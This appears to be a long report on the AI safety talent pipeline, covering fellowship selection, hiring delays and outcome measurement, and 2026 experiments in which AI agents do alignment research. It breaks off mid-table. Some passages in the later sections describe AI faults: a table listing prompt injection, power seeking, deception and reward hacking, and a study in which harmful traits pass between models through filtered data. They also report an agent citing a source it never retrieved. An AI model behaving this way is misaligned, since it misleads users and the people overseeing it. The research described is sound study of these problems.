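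MATS thinks that changing its selection process will not improve its fellows much, because the pool of applicants matters more. Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in four successive cohorts, even as the selection process changed. A limited pool could explain this, but ratings could also stay steady while all the fellows improved, if mentors compare each fellow with the others they have met.

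People also disagree about what makes a good applicant, so someone whom one person would choose might be useless to another. One critic complained in late 2025 that half of MATS's fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival, and that the typical fellow had been getting worse. A MATS staff member replied that this was wrong and that fellows had improved in technical ability, the quality most mentors wanted.

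Qualified applicants seem scarcer outside research. Zurek identified roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance. Most had plenty of applications, but at least a few left places unfilled, which she thought might mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements. The organisers of the residency for generalists made the same complaint about applicants for non-research jobs. But another employer told interviewers that at least 20 people in every hiring round seemed ready for the next stage. These employers may have been filling different jobs, or one may have had a lower standard.

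### Experience, pay and location

Many of the unfilled posts require more experience than a typical fellowship applicant has. A field can therefore reject thousands of graduates and still fail to find a head of operations, even if it makes no mistakes in selection.

This explanation works less well for experienced applicants. Eighteen professionals interviewed about moving into AI safety in 2026 came from a group averaging about 15 years of experience, yet many of them were struggling too. They usually lacked experience in AI safety, which is hard to get without a job in the field. Several people told one public health worker with more than 20 years of experience that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. Some employers do hire for potential. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how its writer, with no machine-learning experience on their CV,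 won a place in autumn 2026 to work with OpenAI's safety team.

Low pay cannot explain the problems at the best-funded fellowships. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, which would be about $200,000 over a full year. MATS offers a $19,200 stipend for its winter 2027 programme, plus free housing and food. These programmes already have plenty of applicants, so higher stipends would mostly increase the number they reject.

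Pay may matter more for the senior people whom employers say they cannot find. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* applies Blank and Stigler's test of whether organisations "desperate" for a certain kind of researcher raised the salary a lot. The organisations have not published the salary records needed to tell. Pay also affects who can get started, because much of the early work that impresses employers is unpaid. People with savings or a well-paid partner can keep trying for longer.

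Location and nationality exclude some candidates. Anthropic requires its fellows to have permission to work full-time in Britain, the United States or Canada, or to obtain it themselves. MATS pays for an American exchange visa if a fellow needs one, but it prefers people to come to Berkeley or London and allows remote work only in exceptional cases. OpenAI's fellowship accepts remote participants. Zurek notes that people in policy who work on American law usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and some public posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree.

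These rules shrink the pool of candidates for a government post far more than the pool for a technical fellowship. Nobody has published how many otherwise suitable applicants each rule removes. An employer could easily find out by recording why it rejected people, and would then know whether paying for visas would bring in more good staff than paying for another training programme.

### What vacancies can show

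Listings on the 80,000 Hours job board suggest strong demand for security skills at AI companies, but a count of advertisements is a rough measure even of demand. A company may advertise one post and hire five people, or fill a senior job through a friend without advertising it. The board's staff also choose which posts to list.

The number of open posts depends heavily on how long organisations take to hire. One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and spent eight months going through eight stages, which included eight hours of written tests and a work trial. An organisation that opens six posts a year and takes eight months to fill each one will have an average of four open at any time (6 × 8 ÷ 12), even if each post attracts an excellent candidate on the first day. If it filled each post in two months, the average would be one.

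A long search can still be a sign that good candidates are rare. To distinguish scarcity from a slow hiring process, an employer would need to record when the people it hired first applied. If they typically apply in the first week and start work eight months later, the process is causing the delay, but if they apply in the seventh month, the employer had to wait for them. Records of how many candidates refused an offer, and why, would also help to show whether pay is too low.

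Some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person, because a bad hire can do harm in a small organisation. A recruiter with experience in regulated finance replied that hiring mistakes are a normal part of business in that industry, and that leaving a post open is usually the bigger risk. Financial firms have large staffs, so one bad hire harms them less than it would a team of eight. Still, organisations that expect dangerous AI within a few years ought to treat each month a post stays empty as a serious loss.

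### Asking everyone to switch

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours made its strongest appeal yet for people to change careers. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, Rodriguez said that superintelligence might be only a year or two away and that most of the necessary work was "badly understaffed". She asked listeners who thought they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She even asked people working to prevent malaria or end factory farming to leave that work, though she found this painful to ask.

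The best argument for the appeal is that employers cannot choose people who never apply. The 80,000 Hours audience includes many experienced people who have thought for years about how to do good, and they are closer to what employers say they lack than another group of graduates would be. Hiring one excellent head of operations might justify many wasted applications. Pivotal also points out that an applicant's own chances may be well above average, although it, like 80,000 Hours, wants people to apply.

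Applying can be worthwhile even at average odds. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) gives a first-hand account of an unsuccessful application to MATS that took 22 hours. At an acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent, applications of that length take about 390 hours per offer, or roughly ten weeks of full-time work. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on getting into a new career, and applicants can do the work in the evenings without resigning first.

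Rejected applicants can answer that most of them spend hours applying and receive nothing. If each of the 804 people who reached MATS's last stage had spent 22 hours, they would together have used nearly nine years of full-time work. Many would have learned little from it, because few organisations explain their rejections. At least three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had left stable, well-paid jobs to enter the field, and seven could no longer keep trying. Where the number of places is fixed, a new applicant who succeeds also displaces somebody else, so the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg wrote in December 2026 of applying in AI safety for months, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Garg used the reading from those months to analyse the projects that four fellowships offer.

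Rodriguez acknowledged much of this. She warned listeners that they might hear nothing back, recalled that some of her lowest moments had come while applying for effective altruist jobs, and said that many people drop out when they see how much work is involved. Her appeal is most convincing for people who have experience that few others have and can apply while keeping their current job, and much less convincing for a junior researcher competing for a place that several others could fill just as well.

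The appeal's argument for haste also applies to employers. Rodriguez cited Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, who calculated that if only a year remains and switching takes three months, a person has nine useful months, and waiting one month loses more than 10 per cent of them. If hiring alone takes eight months, that person has at most four useful months, and an employer who cut the process to two months would add six.

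## Training programmes and what became of their graduates

Many people enter AI safety through a training programme. The Singularity Institute started one of the earliest in June 2009, when 15 readers of the forum Less Wrong spent the summer in a house in Santa Clara, California. The *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* listed projects for the next fellows, including papers on decision theory, a website for estimating the probabilities of future events, and improvements to the forum's wiki. The institute paid for food, lodging and, where necessary, flights, but offered no stipend. By the summer of 2010, volunteers could stay for between one week and three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

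One of the first fellows, a software developer with a job in Sweden, spent five weeks of holiday at the house. The developer returned later that year, found a programming job nearby, and planned to donate part of the pay and keep helping with the institute's projects. This person would be hard to classify in a follow-up study, having moved much closer to AI safety without taking a job in it.

The institute, now MIRI, later held short workshops where mathematicians worked on its research problems. AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, puts participants in small teams that each carry out a research project. MATS followed in 2021 and added an autumn cohort in 2026 as it moved to three cohorts a year, according to MATS (2026). AI companies now run fellowships too, and OpenAI scheduled its first for September 2026 to February 2027.

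### What each kind of programme offers

Introductory courses reach the most people. BlueDot Impact's participants read about a subject such as AI governance and discuss it in online groups, usually alongside a job or a degree. BlueDot has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. These courses give little practice in doing AI safety work, but they help people, such as engineers or civil servants, who have useful skills and know little about the field.

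Skills bootcamps are for people who can program but have not worked with AI models the way safety researchers do. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, takes people who know Python and basic university mathematics and trains them in research engineering for four to five weeks. It also publishes its whole curriculum, so people who don't get a place can teach themselves. Bootcamps can be cheap to run. ML4Good spends about €30,000 on each bootcamp of some 20 participants, or roughly €1,500 per person.

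In a mentored fellowship, participants carry out a research project under an experienced researcher and usually try to publish it. Fellows in the three-month programme at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) spend two weeks exploring the field before they choose a topic with their supervisor's help, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. At Anthropic, fellows studied how one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student acquired the preference, but only if both models started from the same base model. Anthropic reports that harmful traits can spread this way even after researchers filter the data.

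Mentored fellowships give newcomers research experience and a mentor who can recommend them, which many employers want. They are also much more expensive than courses. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists the terms of several programmes:

| Programme | Length | What participants receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Travel, lodging and meals |
| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks | A stipend, meals, transport and research expenses |
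| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000, food and travel support |
| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year |

MATS's ten-week autumn fellowship offered $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing power. That is about $30,000 per fellow, not counting housing, meals and staff.

Policy placements give people the government experience that employers say technical candidates lack. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in policy jobs in Washington, and Talos prepares people for policy work in Europe. Participants work alongside officials and learn how they make decisions, which a policy research fellowship may not teach.

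Most programmes are for beginners, but some newer ones are for people with more experience. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year who can largely direct their own research. Larkin also lists M3, a fellowship for senior security professionals, and an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders. Their participants are closer to the people employers say they lack, though 30 residents a year is few compared with the number who complete the ordinary fellowships.

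### How many people finish each year

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, across about 20 fellowships. That is about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. The paper does not explain how she arrived at the estimate.

Published figures for a few programmes allow a rough check of the estimate. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would produce 360 graduates, and two LASR Labs cohorts would add about 30. The other 18 or so fellowships would need to average roughly 90 to 120 graduates each to make up the rest. Pivotal, a full-time fellowship, had only 38 places in 2025, so the estimate probably includes many people from larger part-time programmes such as SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors for remote research. Someone who spends a few hours a week on a SPAR project gets much less training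 than a full-time fellow.

The estimate may also count people twice if they finish two fellowships in the same year. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay (2025) examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 139 of them (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. People often progress from one programme to the next. For instance, 13 had moved between SPAR and MATS.

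If one in five of the people who finish a fellowship in 2026 finished a second one that year, Zurek's range would still represent about 1,670 to 2,080 people. One in five is almost certainly too high, because the repeat fellowships in Clay's data fall in different years. Double counting therefore cannot explain why the number of graduates is so much larger than the field. But McAleese's 1,100 are full-time workers, while a fellowship lasts a few months. Even if 2,000 fellows all worked full-time for three months, they would do only 500 years of work in total.

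### What became of the graduates

MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10 per cent founded a safety organisation. There may be fewer than one new organisation for every ten participants, because an organisation with three founders from MATS could be counted three times.

A 2024 impact study by MATS covered people who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, 72 alumni responded, 46 per cent of those contacted, and 78 per cent of the respondents were working on alignment. MATS also followed up 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. It reports that within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some safety-related work.

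Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of the people in the nine fellowships he studied were working in AI safety. That would mean the average fellowship does as well as MATS, which surprised several readers. He had no formal definition of this and said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". His data also include people who were still fellows at the time, and may miss people who left the field, since they have less reason to mention a safety fellowship on LinkedIn. He warned readers to treat the figure as a rough indication.

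Many programmes publish even less. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one its full cost per successful outcome. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs' claim that 90 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts. Kairos, which supports university safety groups, raised $50 million after what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

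A success rate of 80 per cent is also unlikely to last if the number of graduates is as high as Zurek expects. Growth of 40 per cent in a year would add 440 jobs to the field's 1,100, enough for about a quarter of 1,670 graduates. Graduates can also replace people who leave, find safety jobs that McAleese did not count, or live on research grants, but these routes would have to provide roughly 900 places to bring the rate up to 80 per cent. Fellowships were much smaller when the people in MATS's figure took part.

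### Why a success rate does not measure the effect of training

Alumni who are doing well may be more willing to answer a survey. MATS received 72 answers, a response rate of 46 per cent, which implies that about 85 of the roughly 157 people it asked did not reply. Based on the survey alone, the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those 85 did, to 90 per cent, if all of them did, though both extremes are implausible.

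MATS acknowledges this problem in a later survey, from 2025, which 123 alumni chose to answer, and calls the results an upper bound on the programme's impact. The results also depend heavily on how jobs are classified. MATS writes that 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents in each cohort work at safety organisations, but its table puts the rate at 83 per cent or higher in every cohort. The table also lists most respondents as working at a leading AI company, so it must count some people in both categories, though few people have two employers.

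Even a perfect survey would not show what the training changed, because fellowships choose people who already want to work on AI safety and are likely to be good at it. Thomas-Walters points out that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that committed might well have found another way into the field. MATS reports that 24 per cent of its winter 2023–24 cohort said they might otherwise have spent the winter on alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent on alignment research with one. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap, and together they make up at most 37 per cent of the cohort.

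In the 2024 study, MATS also asked alumni what difference the programme had made. Seventy-eight per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean even a small chance. Fourteen per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10 per cent by more than six months.

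Some founders gave more specific accounts. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's research programme would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. If he is right, MATS had a real benefit, but counting Timaeus as a new organisation created by MATS would exaggerate it. Founders can be wrong about what they would otherwise have done, but they have thought about it more than most survey respondents.

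A graduate's new job may not add anyone to the field, especially where employers have many suitable juniors to choose from. Respondents to MATS's 2025 survey most often credited the programme with better skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Better skills benefit the field, but a stronger CV may only help one qualified applicant beat another. It also saves employers some work assessing applicants, which is useful when senior staff are short of time.

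### Comparing people on either side of the admission line

Holton and Yagudin, in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, tried to address some of these problems. With colleagues at the consultancy Arb Research, they looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps instead of relying on a survey. They identified those who did more safety research after the camp than before, then judged whether each would have succeeded without it. They tentatively concluded that paying to create new researchers this way was slightly better than funding a typical safety project. The camp commissioned the study, and Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. A larger weakness is that the researchers had to guess what would have happened without the camp.

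Thomas-Walters proposes replacing that guess with a comparison, using a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. An applicant who scores 71 is probably about as able as one who scores 69, but only the first gets a place. If applicants just above the cutoff are much more likely than those just below it to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason.

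This works only if small differences in score are a poor guide to ability, and there is some evidence that they are. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, so many individual ratings moved by a point or more. One of the two strongest performers was first rated "below average".

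Programmes already have the scores, and a researcher could look up most people's jobs and publications without a survey. The programme would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group of any kind, and none seems to have done so since. ML4Good, which was not in the audit, published its own impact assessment in response and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

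MATS could compare summer 2026 applicants who scored just above and just below a cutoff, since the AI-graded score described in its *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* provides a fairly clear one. But applicants just above it had only reached the mentors' review, and their chance of a place was still small. If 5 per cent of them got a place, and a place raised the chance of a safety career by 40 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only two points, which no study of this size could detect.

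A better study would compare the 126 people who received offers with the 63 whom mentors ranked but MATS could not place. If 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second later worked in AI safety, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. The study could therefore detect an effect of 20 points but might miss one of 10. If MATS later gave some of the 63 a place, the researchers would need to keep them in their original group, because they were probably the strongest on the list.

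Most programmes are too small to do this alone. With 30 people on each side of the cutoff and the same success rates, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. If all 17 programmes combined their results, it would fall to between 5 and 6 points, but they could no longer tell which programmes worked best.

Some rejected applicants also reapply or join a different fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If everyone who narrowly missed a place at MATS got an equally good one elsewhere, comparing them with MATS participants would show no effect even if both programmes were excellent. Researchers would need to record who trained elsewhere. They should also publish their definitions before looking at the results, so that a programme can't choose the definition that makes it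 look best.

One reader of the audit suggested going further and admitting one cohort by lottery from the strongest applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that AI may match human abilities within a few years. These are good reasons to hesitate over a lottery, but not to avoid studying old applications, which would not change who gets a place or take up mentors' time.

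Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, not to recruit people who would otherwise never have entered. Researchers can also use a comparison group to test whether MATS speeds up entry, by measuring how long people on each side of the line take to find their first safety job.

A more serious difficulty is that a few exceptional graduates may do most of the good. Someone who works with ML4Good guessed that the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line would not show what the programme did for those three. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true of getting a job, but Hobbhahn's account suggests that a programme can still make a large difference to a very strong participant.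 Such a comparison is therefore a good guide to whether a programme should add ten places, but not to whether it should exist.

### How many research leads can mentors produce?

The fellowships could in principle produce more of the research leads that employers say they lack, but they need existing leads to act as mentors. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 mentors each supervise four fellows a year, and that 15 per cent of fellows lead projects four years later:

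100 × 4 × 0.15 = 60 new leads a year, after a four-year delay

A mentor could realistically take four fellows a year. If MATS ran three cohorts a year the size of its summer 2026 cohort, each mentor would average 3.6 fellows annually. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows, or about three each at one time, according to its retrospective.

The 15 per cent is much less certain, because nobody has published the share of fellows who later lead projects. It also includes people who would have become leads without a fellowship. If two-thirds of them would have, the programmes are responsible for only 5 per cent, or 20 leads a year, and would need 300 mentors to add 60. A threefold error in the programmes' effect changes the estimate as much as a threefold error in the number of mentors, so the lack of a comparison group matters as much here as it does for jobs.

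Giving each mentor eight fellows would double the number who become leads only if the fellows learned just as much. If the share who became leads fell from 15 to 7 per cent, 800 fellows would produce 56 leads, compared with 60 from 400 fellows at the higher rate. This is a reason to be wary of judging programmes by how many people they train.

A shorter delay would also help by producing leads sooner, though each year's fellows would eventually produce the same number. By the end of the sixth year, a four-year delay yields 120 leads, from the first two years' fellows, while a two-year delay yields 240, from the first four years' fellows. A programme for people who already have years of research experience, such as the MATS Residency, could therefore be worth more than its small size suggests.

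### Whether the programmes mainly supply AI companies

Some people object that this training mostly benefits the companies building the most powerful AI systems. Over 40 per cent of Anthropic's first cohort of fellows joined the company full-time, according to the *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also mentor fellows at MATS, which lets them see how potential recruits work. When a philanthropist funds the fellowship, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may gain an employee whose training it did not pay for.

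The best reply comes from Clay's data, which cover many more programmes. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at the leading companies, he estimated that 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked there outside the safety teams. Most alumni working in AI safety were at nonprofits. Anthropic's first cohort is also unusual, since Anthropic pays for the fellowship and a company's fellowship attracts people who want to work there. Fellowships have also helped to start independent organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests the companies' models.

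If fellows stay in the jobs Clay recorded, his estimate addresses the fear that they end up making AI more powerful. But he left safety teams out of the 4.5 per cent, so people who share Yoshua Bengio's view that safety staff also help the companies to release their next models would still see a fellow who joins Anthropic's safety team as part of the problem.

Both sides also need to know where the fellows would otherwise have gone. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 21 per cent said they might have spent those months at a technology company on work unrelated to alignment. A fellowship helps safety if it moves someone from building new models to testing them for dangerous abilities, even though a company still employs them, but harms it if it moves someone from a university to a product team. Clay's snapshot cannot distinguish these cases, but a study of applicants on either side of the admission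 cutoff could, if it recorded each person's employer and team.

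## Experiments on AI systems doing safety research

Training a research lead takes years and uses existing leads' time. If AI systems could do part of the research, each expert might accomplish much more. Several groups tested AI systems on real research problems in 2026 and graded the results.

### Faults that a benchmark can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI systems could find ways of training other AI models to behave better. Two of the three were at Anthropic, one of them as a fellow, and their automated researchers ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic has an interest in the result. They chose ten common faults:

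| Fault | What the model does wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something that conflicts with its own knowledge |
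| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, four AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. Before any training began, another AI system read the code and blocked methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. Each researcher then trained a small, freely available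 model for about 30 minutes, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and posted the score for the other four to learn from.

Every fault had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. The measure of success on each was how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For example, a model that resists 40 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 70 per cent afterwards has closed half the gap to a perfect score, (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40). The automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. Methods also failed if they clearly made the model worse at mathematics,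 general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. But when the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so their success depended on someone choosing several good benchmarks.

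In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on that audit, while Anthropic's training also had to deal with many other problems.

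### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Working for up to eight hours each, they produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five automated researchers for that time would cost $128, at about $4 an hour each, plus the computers used for training, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

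This was not a direct contest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not test their ideas and use the scores to improve them. The automated researchers had about 150 scored attempts per fault, against about four human ideas. The best of many attempts also benefits more from luck. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four about 3 points better. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability, which may reflect the lack of feedback more than a lack of skill. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, automated researchers search for promising methods, and people refine them.

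They also started 30 automated runs from a human idea and let the automated researchers choose the direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, but this doesn't show that automated researchers can do without a research lead, because people had already chosen the faults, benchmarks and rules for both groups, and both had access to the same survey of earlier research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods followed a single approach that builds on a paper from 2023. When the team removed the survey from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but it suggests that the automated researchers relied on the work of human experts even when nobody was guiding them.

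### Questions without a score

Many research questions have no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote each paper, and had spent months on its question, then graded the agent's work.

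One question, from a team that included researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to safety research. The other was how to detect when a model's input data have changed in ways that make its predictions unreliable. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, as did the automated researchers in the benchmark study. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credit for experiments, and web access.

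The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one software bug, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The graders still rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the human researchers' early ones, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five. The other agent gave up on its six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper,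 called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Over 15 rounds of the agents' own reviews, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting a draft, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A competent supervisor would probably have noticed within a day or two that the project needed a new plan.

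Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several leaders of the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have been enough to reject them. When the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model found better data but made many of the same mistakes and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

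Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes from the task rather than the model. With a benchmark, it takes only half an hour of training to get a score showing that an idea failed. Without one, an agent has to judge whether its evidence is good enough and when to abandon a plan. But the studies also set very different standards. The automated researchers competed with people who had eight hours and could not run experiments, while the agents in the NeurIPS study had to match months of human work. Much of well-defined safety research now seems possible to automate, but the evidence that this isn't true of open-ended research comes from only two questions and from models that newer ones have already surpassed.

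### Letting AI build the tests

AI may be able to improve models wherever a good benchmark exists. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could build the benchmarks too, in an experiment at Meta with the company's model Muse Spark 1.1. Working alone, the model produced a test so easy that Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build it, scored 98 out of 100.

People then proposed subjects for new tests. One test was about whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person described the aim in one sentence, and 65.9 when a person made the test much harder by writing detailed instructions and selecting the source material. On another test, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed elsewhere, detailed help lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

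A test can be hard because it is broken, so Li and colleagues had AI judges look for such problems. The judges found tasks whose files gave away the answers, and they found that the agent had cited a source it never retrieved. These judges were also Muse Spark 1.1, so they may have missed mistakes that the model tends to make. Still, the experiment suggests that a person who knows exactly what to measure, and how, can add much more than one who supplies a general aim.

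Another system, *ReSI* (2026), goes beyond fixing one fault at a time and improves a model's safety over repeated rounds. It uses a fixed test to decide which changes to keep, so someone still has to choose that test well.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

The companies' figures cover far more work than these experiments, but they are self-reported and concern AI research in general, not just safety research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

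The AI agents still need a lot of human help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the figures probably omit much of the open-ended work. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

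Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions, though the company offers this only as an anecdote. If the same happened at safety organisations, it could ease the shortage of mentors, because senior researchers could spend less time on routine problems and more on teaching juniors to choose good questions.

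Anthropic published its own measurements eleven days later. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The company based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and reported no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. It did not say what share of its safety research Claude led. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of all computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-driven work. Safety researchers there may therefore be using AI agents more heavily than their colleagues, though a single week may not be typical.

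Outsiders have begun to check such claims. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the company's own evidence too weak to show that automated research posed very little risk, although other evidence led METR to agree with that conclusion. It recommended larger and better-designed staff surveys. METR later spent August to October inside Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mainly through helping researchers rather than replacing them.

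### Whether AI relieves the shortage or moves it

Some people conclude that AI will relieve the shortage of safety experts. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people still choose the direction of the work, but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. At that ratio, the 1,100 workers in McAleese's count could do the work of 110,000.

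This conclusion assumes that much of the important work can be scored reliably, or that agents will soon manage without a score. It also assumes that safety organisations can afford the computing power and that AI does not increase the need for safety research just as quickly. The last assumption is doubtful, because companies use the same agents to build more powerful models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that AI systems trained on problems with checkable answers may become better at making AI more capable than at aligning it. Chen and colleagues also worry that some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower than their 30-minute training runs.

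Others conclude that AI shifts the shortage to people who can set problems and check results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened with programming at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts limit it. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

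Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research lead who runs one project a year spends 20 per cent of the time choosing and planning the work, 60 per cent supervising the experiments and 20 per cent checking the results. If AI takes over the experiments, the number of projects depends on how long the checking takes:

| | Choosing | Experiments | Checking | Projects per lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
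| Without AI | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1 |
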